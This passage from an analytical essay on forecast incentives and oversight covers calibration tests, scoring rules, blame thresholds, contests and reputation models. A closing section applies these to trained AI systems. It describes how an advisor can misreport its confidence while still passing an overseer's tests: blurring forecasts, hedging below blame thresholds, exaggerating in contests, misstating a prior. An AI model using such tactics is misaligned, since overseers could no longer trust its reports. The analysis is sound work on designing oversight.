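| Truthful | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 80% | pass | 0.16 |
| Hedger | 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 60% | 60% | 40% | pass | 0.24 |
| Overclaimer | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | fail | 0.20 |

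The test allows an average gap of 0.1 between forecasts and frequencies. The truthful forecaster and the hedger both have a gap of zero. It rained on three of the five days when the hedger said 60% and on two of the five when it said 40%. The overclaimer fails because it rained on only four of the five days when it said 100%, and on one of the days when it said 0%. Its average gap is 20 percentage points, or 0.28 on the paper's scale, which combines the gaps for rain and for no rain.

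The overclaimer has a better Brier score than the hedger, 0.20 against 0.24, but an overseer who keeps whoever passes the calibration test would keep the hedger and dismiss the overclaimer. The overclaimer's forecasts are also easier to correct. It sorts the days exactly as the truthful forecaster does, so Foster and Hart's calibeating will change its 100% to 80% and its 0% to 20%, which improves its score to the truthful forecaster's 0.16. Calibeating can't improve the hedger's forecasts, because they are already calibrated.

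The ranking of these two does depend on the scoring rule. Under the logarithmic score, the hedger's average penalty is 0.67, while the overclaimer's is infinite because it rained on a day when the overclaimer had ruled rain out. Even if the overclaimer had forecast 99% and 1% instead of 100% and 0%, its average penalty would have been 0.93. An overseer who faces large losses when an event that was ruled out happens may well prefer the hedger.

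The truthful forecaster's lead over the hedger is more reliable, because truthful forecasts score at least as well in the long run as any blurred version of them under every proper scoring rule.

Jain and Perchet prove that calibration permits every blurring of this kind and nothing else. Let q be the true probability on a given day and p the stated one. Calibration requires only that, over all the days with the same p, the average of q equals p. The stated forecasts must therefore have the right average, but they can vary less than the true probabilities. Statisticians call this a mean-preserving contraction. Its cost in Brier score is

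Average of (p − q)² = variance of q − variance of p.

In the rain example, the variance of the true probabilities is 0.09 and that of the hedger's forecasts is 0.01. The difference of 0.08 equals the gap between their scores, 0.16 and 0.24. An advisor that always says 50% is still calibrated, but its forecasts have zero variance, so it scores 0.09 worse than the true probabilities would.

The hedger can't simply say 60% whenever it believes 80%, because a long record would show that its "60%" days are rainy 80% of the time. It has to mix in some days on which it believes 20%. In the long run, it needs one of those for every two days on which it believes 80%. (The table mixes them one to four and still comes out right, because ten days leave room for luck.)

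In another of Jain and Perchet's examples, a financial platform knows each day whether the chance of a good market is 5% or 95%. Precise forecasts improve its reputation, but vague ones keep users on the site longer as they look for more information. For some weights on these two aims, the best policy that keeps the platform calibrated is to say 15% or 85%. When it believes 5%, it says 15% eight times out of nine and 85% the ninth time. So it sometimes tells users nearly the opposite of what it believes, yet its record remains perfectly calibrated. The test does stop it from exaggerating, because it would like to say 0% and 100% but can't do so regularly and still pass.

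The theorem assumes that the process is stable, so that long-run frequencies converge, and that the advisor faces a large penalty for failing the test. It also assumes that the user believes the forecasts as stated as long as the advisor passes.

A user who ignores the stated numbers and learns from experience can also be exploited. In one of Jain and Perchet's games, the user gradually learns which action has worked best after each of two signals, "low" and "high". The advisor uses the signals honestly for half the game and then swaps them. Because the user is slow to adjust, the advisor earns an average of about 2.55 per period, compared with at most 2 under the calibration test.

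### Tests that ask for more than forecasts

Each way around the impossibility results drops one of Sandroni's assumptions. *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) drops the assumption that the overseer sees only the forecasts the advisor actually made. Before any data arrive, the advisor must hand over a complete theory, which gives its forecast after every possible history, including those that never happen. For 20 yes/no events, that is about a million forecasts.

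The overseer chooses an infinite list of outcome sequences in advance, such that every finite history is the beginning of at least one of them. The overseer then marks out a zone around each listed sequence, containing sequences that start the same way. The zones are so narrow that, according to the advisor's theory, the outcome will almost certainly miss them all. The advisor fails if the outcome still lands in some zone no matter how narrow the overseer makes them. A true expert passes with probability one. If an advisor picks its theory at random, there are outcomes on which it is certain to fail, however it randomizes.

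This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Olszewski and Sandroni say they neither claim that an ignorant advisor is likely to fail nor confidently advocate the test. For any finite list of processes, an ignorant advisor can choose a theory that will probably pass under all of them. A modified test can reject a theory after finitely many outcomes, but there is no limit on how many it might need. An AI model can answer far more hypothetical questions than a person can, which makes its theory easier to collect, but the overseer still wouldn't know how long to wait for a verdict.

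### Tests for a known kind of process

An overseer who knows what kind of process produces the outcomes no longer has to pass every conceivable expert. The simplest case in Sandroni and Shmaya is a coin with a constant but unknown bias. To pass, the advisor must state the same probability every time, and that probability must match the long-run frequency.

This idea also works with finite data. Suppose the overseer tosses the coin 400 times and allows a margin of 5 percentage points. An advisor who knows the bias will pass at least 95% of the time, and one who picks a number at random will pass about 10% of the time.

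The advantage disappears if the overseer lets the advisor learn along the way. Sandroni and Shmaya consider exchangeable processes, in which the order of the outcomes carries no information. Such a process behaves like a coin with a randomly drawn bias, so a true expert may start unsure of the bias and revise its forecasts as the tosses come in. An ignorant advisor can pretend to do the same. Sandroni and Shmaya construct a test that an ignorant advisor can't be sure of passing, but it needs an infinite record. They prove that such an advisor can manipulate every test that uses a finite record.

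The finite coin test works only if the overseer is right about the process. Supplier failures rise in recessions and fall in recoveries, so a true expert would change its forecasts and fail a test that requires them to stay constant.

### Contracts that only experts accept

If expertise consists only of knowing probabilities, the overseer cannot screen out ignorant advisors by offering a contract that every expert would accept, because it would also attract every ignorant advisor. Whatever an ignorant advisor believes, some expert could believe nearly the same, and the contract is then worth about the same to both. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) restates this earlier impossibility result by Olszewski and Sandroni.

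The answer changes when expertise means the ability to find things out. Suppose one theory gives a drug trial a 75% chance of success and another gives it 25%. An expert can run a pilot study that points to the right theory three times out of four. Suppose also that the overseer pays the advisor $450, asks it to name the less likely result, and charges it $1,000 if that result occurs.

An advisor who finds both theories equally plausible and can't run the study will pay the penalty half the time, for an expected loss of $50. With the study, the advisor pays it only three times in eight. If the study costs $50, the expected gain is $25, so the advisor accepts.

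This contract is unusually practical because it needs only one event. But it deters only ignorant advisors who know they are unsure. An advisor who is wrongly certain of the optimistic theory expects to gain $200 and signs. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to every expert can deter every ignorant advisor. The contract also requires the overseer to know roughly what research costs and how much it improves the forecasts, and the advisor to care about expected money.

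In *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, Barreras and Riascos (2016) compare each advisor with a rival instead of relying on research. Their contract pays each advisor the amount by which its Brier score beats the rival's, plus a small bonus. An informed advisor can always expect at least the bonus. If an uninformed advisor knows only that the probability is either 20% or 80%, its safest forecast is 50%, which trails an informed rival by 0.09 on average. With a bonus of 0.05, the uninformed advisor would therefore expect to lose 0.04 in the worst case.

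The bonus has to stay below 0.09 here. The formula in the paper's proof would set it at 0.18, which is too high to deter anyone, though the argument works with a smaller one. A bigger weakness is the assumption that the ignorant advisor judges the contract by its worst case and thinks the rival may be informed. Two ignorant advisors who agreed to give identical forecasts would both collect the bonus.

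### Comparing advisors

An overseer can compare two advisors without a contract. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proposed in 2008 that the overseer check which advisor gave the higher probability to what happened. To do this, the overseer multiplies together the probabilities that each advisor gave to the actual outcomes, then divides one product by the other to get the likelihood ratio. If one of the two is a true expert, then within a fixed time either the test will very probably identify it or the other's forecasts will have been close to the expert's.

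In the ten-day rain example, the ratio favours the truthful forecaster over the hedger by 5.6 to 1. It grows by about 19% a day on average, so it should pass 100 to 1 after about four weeks.

Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, use this ratio to rank forecasters and prove that the ranking is essentially the only one that satisfies three reasonable conditions, such as not depending on the forecasters' names. They stress that it is only a ranking. Suppose the chance of rain is 50% each day, and one forecaster always says 60% and the other 10%. After ten days, five of them rainy, the ratio is about 135 to 1 in favour of the first forecaster, although both are wrong.

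Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart's cross-calibration test, also from 2008, checks calibration after grouping the days by what both advisors said. This would catch the hedger. On days when the hedger says 60%, it rains 80% of the time in the long run when the truthful forecaster says 80%, and 20% of the time when the truthful forecaster says 20%. The hedger's 60% is therefore wrong in both groups, while the truthful forecaster's numbers are right. Ten days are too few to show this reliably, since one of the groups contains a single day.

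Comparison is the most widely usable of these escapes for an overseer with a finite record. It requires only that the advisors answer the same questions, but its guarantees depend on one of them being well informed. Foster and Vohra report a proof by Olszewski and Sandroni that if no advisor knows the truth, each can pass a comparative test on its own, however the data turn out. If an advisor knows exactly how its rival forecasts, it also knows the test in advance, so Sandroni's theorem applies again. Two copies of the same AI model are therefore poor rivals, since they will mostly agree and each can predict the other.

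An overseer who has no good rival forecaster to compare an advisor with can use a simple rule instead. In the rain example, the rule that yesterday's weather will continue gives the same forecasts as the overclaimer and scores 0.20. The hedger scores 0.24, which is worse, so its advice is less useful than the rule. The comparison can't show whether the hedger knows more than it is saying.

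## How rewards change honesty and effort in theory

A proper scoring rule gives an advisor a reason to report what it believes, but only if the advisor wants the best possible average score. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) notes that the classical rules assume this motive, and also assume that a single probability distribution can express the advisor's belief. Many advisors also want other things, such as a dependable income, a win over their rivals or a reputation for good judgement. Even an advisor that would report honestly may not do any research, because research takes effort and a proper rule can reward that effort very little.

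### Advisors who dislike risk

Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, give the example of an investor who pays an analyst to forecast whether a project will succeed. The payment is

100 × [1 − (r − x)²],

where r is the stated probability of success, and x is 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails. This is the Brier score turned into money. An analyst who believes 75% and says so receives 93.75 after a success and 43.75 after a failure, or 81.25 on average. Saying 50% brings 75 whatever happens. An analyst who dislikes risk enough would rather have the certain 75 than tell the truth.

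Such an analyst can do better still with a number in between. At 50% the two payments are equal, so a small step towards the truth raises the average payment and adds hardly any risk. The best report satisfies

stated odds = believed odds × (value of an extra dollar after a success ÷ value of an extra dollar after a failure).

A risk-averse analyst cares less about an extra dollar when already well paid, so the fraction is below one for any belief above 50%. If the value of money grows with its logarithm, a common assumption in economics, an analyst who believes 75% says about 66%. The distortion is proportionally larger for rare events. If the same analyst believes that a supplier has a 1% chance of failing, the analyst will say 7%, because the honest answer would pay only 1.99 if the supplier failed.

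With a long record an overseer can undo this hedging, since the analyst reports 66% every time they believe 75%. Liu and Saona survey several ways to deal with it in advance. One, which Fang and colleagues described in 2010, is to adjust the payments. If the analyst's satisfaction is the square root of the payment, the investor can pay in proportion to the square of the score. Reporting the true belief then pays 87.89 or 19.14, and reporting 50% pays 56.25. The square root cancels the square, so the analyst again does best by reporting honestly. Liu and Saona also derive every proper rule for analysts who value a payment z at −e^(−θz), where θ measures the dislike of risk. The ordinary theory carries over once e^(−θs) replaces each payment s. The investor has to know how risk-averse the analyst is to use either approach, or to leave the payments alone and correct the reports afterwards.

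Paying in lottery tickets avoids that problem, because the score sets the analyst's chance of winning a fixed prize. In the example, an honest report gives a 93.75% chance of the prize after a success and a 43.75% chance after a failure, or 81.25% overall, while saying 50% gives 75%. An analyst who prefers a better chance of the prize will tell the truth, however much they dislike risk.

Without lotteries, an investor who doesn't know the analyst's attitude to risk can learn very little. Liu and Saona prove that, leaving aside claims of certainty, only two kinds of rule are proper at every degree of risk aversion. Under the first, the payment doesn't depend on the report, and under the second, the analyst gets a higher amount if the outcome they called more likely occurs and a lower amount if it doesn't. The investor then learns only which side of 50% the analyst is on, and can't tell a supplier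 with a 1% chance of failing from one with a 10% chance.

### Punishing only confident failures

Even a risk-neutral advisor will hedge if the overseer reacts only to some failures. Suppose the overseer ignores successes and punishes a failed forecast only if the advisor stated 80% or more. An advisor that puts the chance of success at q expects to be punished with probability 1 − q if it states 80% or more, but it faces no risk if it states 79%. Any advisor with some doubt will therefore state less than 80%, and one that is 99% sure will give the same answer as one that is 79% sure.

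A reward for success can fix this. Suppose the advisor loses B when punished and earns b for a correct forecast of 80% or more. If it believes it will be correct with probability q, it expects to gain from stating such a number when qb > (1 − q)B, or equivalently when q > B/(B + b). If the punishment is four times the reward, this threshold is 80%.

An overseer may use a Brier score and also punish an advisor that states 80% or more and turns out wrong. If the advisor believes a higher probability q, saying just under 80% worsens its expected score by (q − 0.8)² but avoids an expected punishment of (1 − q)B, where B is the size of the punishment. If B is worth 0.1 Brier points, the advisor does better by hedging whenever its belief is between 80% and 90%. At 85%, for instance, hedging worsens its expected score by 0.0025 but avoids an expected punishment of 0.015. Above 90%, it does better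 by reporting its actual belief. Its record will then contain no forecasts between 80% and 90%, and a cluster just below 80% for events that happen more often than stated. The overseer can look for this gap, although an advisor that favours certain round numbers might leave a similar one.

The threat of dismissal works like a blame threshold, and an advisor can avoid dismissal by leaving conditions out of the advice. *Why do experts give simple advice?* (Davies, 2022) models an expert who can recommend an action outright ("order from a second supplier") or attach a condition ("order from a second supplier if the first one pays its taxes late"). The condition helps only if the expert is competent, which neither the expert nor the client knows. Unconditional advice is right half the time whoever gives it, so no one can judge the expert's competence from its outcome.

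Suppose half of all experts are competent, and a condition attached by a competent expert raises the chance of the right decision from 50% to 70%. After conditional advice, a right decision raises the probability that the expert is competent to 58%, and a wrong one lowers it to 38%. If the client keeps the expert only when this probability is at least 50%, the expert loses the job 40% of the time after conditional advice and never after unconditional advice. By Davies's formula, the expert will attach the condition only if they value the job at most a quarter as much as a correct decision.

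The client can remove the temptation by promising to keep the expert after one mistake, or by making clear that the job will end even after a success. Even without a sharp threshold, experts may give simple advice if they lose more from looking worse than they gain from looking better. Davies proves that they always attach the condition if their payoff rises in proportion to their reputation.

### Contests

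Forecasting competitions usually add up each contestant's scores and give the prize to whoever has the highest total. In *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) proved that contestants in such a competition do not necessarily become honest as the number of questions grows, as many people had assumed they would.

The simplest case has one question and two contestants. One knows that the chance of rain is 30%. The other knows only that it is either 30% or 70%, and so believes 50%. If the second contestant honestly says 50%, the first will win unless it rains, so the second has a 30% chance of winning. The second can raise that to 40% by tossing a coin to decide whether to claim that it will certainly rain or that it certainly won't, even if the first responds as well as possible by claiming that it certainly won't.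 The organiser then receives two claims of certainty from contestants who believe 30% and 50%.

Exaggeration lowers a contestant's average score but widens the range of possible scores, which helps anyone who is behind. A contestant who is far ahead wants a narrower range. Monroe and colleagues compare this to sport, where the trailing team tries long shots and the leading team slows the game down.

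The leader still has a motive to move its forecasts toward its rival's when there are many questions. Suppose there are 50 questions, the leader is right to believe 70% on each, and its only rival always says 50%. If the leader honestly reports 70%, it wins outright if fewer than 20 events go against it. If it says 60%, it wins with up to 22. Saying 60% worsens its average Brier score from 0.21 to 0.22 but raises its chance of winning from 93% to 99%.

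Monroe and colleagues prove a general version for a leader who knows the true probabilities and rivals who know nothing. With a large enough lead and enough questions, a leader who moves every forecast halfway to 50% wins whenever it would have won by being honest, and sometimes when it wouldn't have. For example, a leader who believes the probability is 90% does better by saying 70% in any such contest with at least 32 questions. The gain becomes tiny as the number of questions grows, since the leader would almost certainly win anyway. But the leader gains nothing by being honest either, so the contest gives it no reason to report its real beliefs.

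Two contestants of similar skill who can't predict each other's answers will stay closer to the truth. Each contestant's chance of winning then rises almost in proportion to their score, so they do best by trying to score well. The proof requires, roughly, that a contestant's chance of winning stays between 20% and 80%. In a long contest, even a small difference in skill will eventually push that chance outside the range. Monroe and colleagues also expect exaggeration in contests with more contestants, because each one has to beat the best of the others' scores.

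They suggest showing contestants less of the leaderboard, or drawing the winner by a lottery that favours high scores and excludes the weakest contestants. They also conjecture that the best forecaster still usually wins the ordinary format. If so, an overseer could use a contest to choose an advisor, but shouldn't assume that the probabilities submitted in it are what the contestants believe.

### Looking competent

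An advisor that has no score to earn or prize to win may still want the overseer to think it competent. Economists model this by making the advisor's reward depend on the overseer's opinion of its ability after seeing both the advice and the outcome. In these models, wanting to look competent can lead the advisor to shift its reports towards common opinion or away from it.

An advisor that wants to look able may repeat common opinion even when it has evidence against it. In one example, everyone thinks a supplier has a 10% chance of failing. Half of all advisors are able, and their private evidence points to the right outcome 80% of the time. For the other half, it does so 50% of the time. An advisor that doesn't know which kind it is finds evidence of trouble, which raises its estimate of the chance of failure to 17%. If the overseer assumes that predictions reflect private evidence, it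 will put the chance that the advisor is able at 62% if the prediction proves right and 29% if it proves wrong. Predicting failure therefore gives the advisor an expected reputation of 34%, compared with 56% for predicting survival. The advisor predicts survival, so the overseer doesn't learn about the evidence of trouble.

Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen studied this problem more generally in 2006, and Valsecchi's survey *Learning from Experts* (2018) summarises their findings. If the overseer expects honest reports, the expert has a reason to misreport. When common opinion is strong enough, the expert's messages carry no information. Even in the best case, the expert can convey which way its evidence points but not how strongly, so an overseer who wanted a percentage would in effect get only "more likely" or "less likely".

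Experts who speak in turn have a further reason to conform. In a 1990 model by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, able experts all see the same evidence, while the others see noise. Disagreement between two experts therefore suggests that at least one of them isn't able. If both make the same mistake, they share the blame, so the second expert may copy the first instead of reporting their own evidence.

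In 1996, Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole found an effect in the opposite direction. In their model, a manager knows their own ability and decides in each period how much to invest. Able managers have more precise information and react to it more strongly, so at first managers overreact to new information to look able. Later they react too little, because a large change would suggest that their earlier decisions were wrong. Valsecchi also describes a 2007 model by Wei Li in which changing one's mind can signal ability, if able experts' evidence improves faster than others'. An overseer therefore can't correct for the wish to look competent by always moving forecasts in the same direction.

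*Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (Lukyanov, 2026) looks for a way to make forecasters more willing to revise. Two forecasters each report once, receive new evidence and report again. Between the two reports, a platform may show one of them the other's first report. Learning that a colleague agreed can encourage a less able forecaster to stand by the first answer and ignore the new evidence. But if the platform sometimes reveals agreement and never reveals disagreement, a forecaster who is shown nothing has some reason to think the colleague disagreed.

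Under Lukyanov's conditions, the most accurate policy reveals just enough agreement for that hint to work. In one illustration, it produces only about three more correct decisions per thousand than full disclosure. If missing one of the two possible outcomes is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it can be better to reveal nothing. The model also has an equilibrium in which both forecasters ignore their evidence, and no disclosure policy helps in that case.

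### Why honest advisors may not do the research

An advisor can be honest without knowing anything useful. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2020) illustrates this with a biased coin. An expert has to forecast tomorrow's toss and can practise today, at a fixed cost per toss. Every bias is equally likely at first, so after n tosses with k heads, the honest forecast of heads is (k + 1)/(n + 2). An expert who never tosses the coin can honestly say 50%. Every proper rule rewards the honest forecast, however many tosses it is based on, but some rules make more tosses worth their cost.

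If the investor's formula pays at most 100 and each toss costs 0.01, an expert whose coin seems roughly fair stops after only about 50 tosses, when the forecast is still typically about 7 percentage points off. After n tosses, one more shifts the forecast by about 1/(2n) and raises the expected payment by about 25/n², which falls below 0.01 at around n = 50. Halving the error takes four times as many tosses, and the payments have to be 16 times as large to make those tosses worthwhile.

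Neyman and colleagues prove a similar law for a broad class of proper rules. As tosses become cheap, the expert's average error is proportional to the fourth root of the cost per toss, multiplied by an index:

∫₀¹ [x(1 − x) / R″(x)]^(1/4) dx.

Here R(x) is the expected payment to an honest expert who believes x, and R″ measures how sharply that payment curves. More curvature makes a small improvement in knowledge worth more. A fair comparison of rules requires scaling the payments so that an expert who knows nothing earns nothing and a perfectly informed one earns the same average amount under each rule. The index is then about 0.279 for the Brier score and 0.260 for the logarithmic score, so the logarithmic score leaves an error about 7% smaller for the same money. The paper also identifies the rule with the lowest index.

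### The V-shaped rule

In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022) consider an advisor who either does or skips a single piece of research. They look for the proper scoring rule, with every payment between 0 and 1, that makes the research most valuable to the advisor.

Suppose the advisor starts at 50%, and research will move its belief to 90% or 10%. The quadratic rule pays 1 − (r − x)², where r is the reported probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Under this rule, the expected payment is 0.75 without research and 0.91 with it, a gain of 0.16. The best rule pays 1 if the advisor picks the correct side of 50% and 0 otherwise, so research raises the expected payment from 0.50 to 0.90, a gain of 0.40. Research that costs the advisor 0.30 is worth doing only under the second rule.

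A graph of the advisor's expected payment against its belief forms a V with its lowest point at the prior, the belief before research. The same idea works for other priors. For a supplier with a 10% chance of failing, an advisor that states more than 10% gets 1 if the supplier fails and nothing if it survives. An advisor that states less gets 1/9 if the supplier survives and nothing if it fails. Before any research, both bets are worth 0.10. Afterwards, the advisor can pick the better one. If μ is the prior and q the belief after research, the expected gain is

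average of max(q − μ, 0) ÷ max(μ, 1 − μ).

| Belief before research | Belief after research | Gain under the quadratic rule | Gain under the V-shaped rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% or 10%, equally likely | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 55% or 45%, equally likely | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 40% for a fifth of suppliers, 2.5% for the rest | 0.0225 | 0.067 |

The quadratic rule does especially badly when research changes the forecast only a little. Li and colleagues prove that its gain is never less than the square of the V-shaped rule's gain, and both examples that start at 50% reach that minimum.

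The drawback of the V-shaped rule is that it scores only which side of the prior the advisor's answer falls on. An advisor that believes 90% earns the same by saying 51%, 90% or 99%, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper. Li and colleagues point out that mixing in a little of a strictly proper rule makes the advisor's true belief the single best answer. If the quadratic rule supplies a tenth of the payment, research in the first example is still worth 0.376. But saying 60% instead of 90% then lowers the advisor's expected payment by only 0.009, which any fear of blame could outweigh.

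The V-shaped rule also depends on a correct prior. Suppose the overseer puts the lowest point at 50% but the advisor already believes 90%. Research that would move the advisor's belief to 80% or 100% can't move it below 50%, so it adds nothing to the advisor's expected score under the V-shaped rule, though it adds 0.01 under the quadratic rule.

Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, study overseers who don't know what the advisor's research might reveal and want the best guarantee across all the possibilities. If the advisor can keep refining its forecast, familiar rules can give the best guarantee. The quadratic rule does so for a broad class of estimates from large samples, and the logarithmic rule does so when the advisor learns from repeated coin tosses. Chen and Yu cap the average payment instead of each payment, so they can include the logarithmic rule, whose penalties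 have no limit.

Risk aversion affects effort as well as honesty. Liu and Saona consider a prior of 50% and research that moves it to 75% or 25%, under the rule that pays 1 for the right side and 0 for the wrong one. The research is worth 0.25 to an advisor that doesn't mind risk and 0.263 to a moderately risk-averse one, which values the lower chance of getting nothing. For an extremely risk-averse advisor the value approaches zero, because it looks only at the worst case, which is a payment of nothing with or without the research.

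### Scoring many questions jointly

Li and colleagues show that when an overseer has several questions, scoring each one separately and adding up the results can waste most of the incentive. For example, an advisor might face ten questions, each with even odds, and be able to do research that has a one-in-ten chance of settling each of them. The maximum total reward is 1, so each question can earn at most 0.1. If the overseer scores the questions separately with the V-shaped rule, the research raises the advisor's expected reward by only 0.05.

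Now suppose the advisor does the research first and then chooses the one question that will count. The research has a 65% chance of settling at least one of the ten questions, so it is worth about 0.33. With 100 questions and a one-in-a-hundred chance of settling each, the research is worth 0.005 without this choice and 0.32 with it. But the advisor gets no reward for its other answers, so it has no reason to take care over them.

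*Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022) analyses advisors that can choose which questions to work on. One of its rules rewards the advisor only if it correctly predicts a set number of questions from a recommended group. Another adds up separate scores but limits the total to between zero and a maximum. Even if the separate scores encourage honest answers, these limits can undo that unless the designer chooses the rest of the rule with care. An advisor that expects to finish near the maximum has a reason to play safe, and one that expects to finish near zero has a reason to gamble.

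### Which assumptions fit a trained AI system

These models describe people who want money, prizes or careers. Proper scoring rules assume that forecasters maximise their expected score, and reinforcement learning, which adjusts an AI system to raise its average reward, fits that assumption better than most people do. If the reward is the Brier score, training favours honest probabilities without the lottery tickets or adjusted payments used to correct for people's attitudes to risk. Training this way doesn't guarantee that the system will learn to report honest probabilities or continue to do so afterwards.

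The advantage disappears if the developer converts the score into a different reward. The argument about blame thresholds does not depend on a human fear of punishment. If training penalises only wrong answers given with at least 80% confidence, and gives nothing for right ones, an AI earns the highest average reward by always stating less than 80% confidence.

Training can also create contests. Suppose a developer samples two answers to the same question and rewards only the one with the better score. If the event has a 70% chance, an answer of 100% will beat an answer of 70% seven times in ten. The training then favours exaggeration, even though the scoring rule is proper.

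Reputation models apply to a system without a career if its reward is someone's impression of it, as when human raters mark answers before anyone knows the outcome. An answer that matches common opinion may look competent to these raters whether or not it is right. Models of dismissal also require the system to want to stay in use and to foresee how the overseer will decide, and nothing in the theory shows that a trained system does either.

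An AI system's searches, reading and computing time are comparable to human effort only if the developer deducts for them in the reward or limits their use. Otherwise, any expected gain justifies more research. If the developer does deduct for them, the coin example applies, and halving the error can require 16 times the reward.

The case for the V-shaped rule is weaker for AI because it depends on a cap on payments, and a developer can increase reward points without spending money. Multiplying the quadratic score by 2.5 raises the value of research in the first example to 0.40, the same as under the V-shaped rule, and keeps the incentive to state an exact probability. The V-shaped rule also doesn't make the benefit of research much easier for a learning system to distinguish from random variation in its rewards. In that example, the average gain in score from research is 0.67 times the gain's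 standard deviation under the quadratic rule and 0.69 times under the V-shaped rule. Only training runs can show how much the choice of rule matters in practice.

Unlike an employer, a developer can measure the prior. It can run one copy of the system without the supplier's files and another with them, and see how far the forecast moves. If the first answer sets the rewards for the second, the system can gain by misstating the first, so the developer needs to score that answer separately. A system that gives different probabilities when asked the same question twice may not have a single belief for any scoring rule to reveal.

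## Experiments on people who judge forecasts after the event

An advisor benefits from strategic hedging only if the people who judge it blame a hedged forecast less than a plain one. Psychologists have studied this by describing a forecast or decision, revealing what happened next, and asking people to rate the forecaster or decision-maker. Their results suggest that a vague range protects an advisor, that using words instead of numbers can help or hurt, and that the wording that looks best after a failure is often not the best overall.

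### Judging a decision by its result

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that kept him from working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. Each student read one version in which the operation succeeded and another, placed far from the first in the questionnaire, in which the man died. They rated the quality of the thinking behind the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average was 0.85 after the success and −0.05 after the death.

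As the supplier example showed, a bad outcome can be a good reason to think less of an advisor when the overseer doesn't know how well founded the forecast was. Baron and Hershey removed this reason by giving the students all the relevant information the physician had, including the 8% risk, so the death added no relevant information.

The same bias appeared with gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where no one could have known more than the odds. On a scale from −30 to 30, a man who turned down a sure $200 for an 80% chance of $300 got an average rating of 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200 instead, his rating still depended on how the gamble would have turned out, averaging 15.1 if it would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

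Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online. Each person saw only one outcome, as a real reviewer does, and had to state the 8% risk correctly before giving a rating. Ratings of the physician's decision averaged 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a gap of 1.10 standard deviations (d). When the patient made the decision himself, d was 0.77. No group rated the decision without learning the outcome, so the experiment can't show whether success raises ratings or death lowers them.

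People show the bias even when they believe that outcomes shouldn't count. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students, and the seven who said that outcomes shouldn't count still gave better ratings after successes. In the replication only 44 people said so, and they still showed a bias of 0.64 standard deviations. So if an overseer tells reviewers to ignore the result, most of them will disagree, and the few who agree will still be influenced by it.

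### Seeing the outcome as more likely than it was

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once people know what happened, to think it was more predictable than it was. The classic experiments are in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975). In one design, described in the article *Hindsight bias*, students read about an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. They then gave the probability they would have assigned to each of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Four of the five groups had first been given a supposed outcome, different for each group. Fischhoff found that people gave a higher probability to whatever they believed had happened, whether or not it was true, and were mostly unaware that the information had influenced them.

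The average effect of hindsight bias is modest. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found a d of 0.39. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), an earlier analysis of 122 studies, called the effect small, but its correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a d of about 0.35, close to the later estimate. Both found larger effects for general-knowledge questions, which resemble an overseer's work less than case histories do. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists one successful replication of the 1975 experiments, with 890 people and a d of 0.60, and two failed ones.

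After the supplier fails, a reviewer with this bias might decide that anyone could have seen a 30% risk. An honest forecast of 10% then looks careless, and one of 1% looks absurd. An advisor that expects such reviews therefore has another reason to overstate small risks.

Outcome bias doesn't depend on this mistake about the odds, since Baron and Hershey found it in people who had been told the odds. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch, in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, also conclude that the two biases affect judgments independently. A reviewer who accepts that 10% was a reasonable estimate may still think less of the advisor because the supplier failed.

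### When an "unlikely" event happens

Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2018) point out in *When unlikely outcomes occur* that people usually take "unlikely" to mean about 20%, so about one "unlikely" event in five should happen. In their experiments, forecasters who had called such an event "unlikely" lost more credibility when it happened than those who had said "20%" or "10–30%". In an earlier paper, *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty* (2017), the same researchers found that the format made no difference before the outcome was known.

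This seems to show that vague words do little to protect a forecaster, but these experiments covered only forecasts that had turned out badly. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) also tested forecasts that turned out well. Participants imagined asking a financial advisor about a company's stock. The advisor said that the stock was "unlikely" or "likely" to rise substantially, or gave a chance of about 20% or 70% (25% or 75% in a second experiment). Participants imagined following the forecast, investing if the probability was high and not investing if it was low, and then learned whether the stock had risen or fallen. They rated the forecast's accuracy, the credit or blame the advisor deserved, and how far they would trust the advisor in future. The researchers combined these ratings into a credibility score.

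| Forecast | What the stock did | More credible format | d, first experiment (258 people) | d, second experiment (601 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low probability | Rose | Number | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Low probability | Fell | Word | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| High probability | Rose or fell | No significant difference | – | – |

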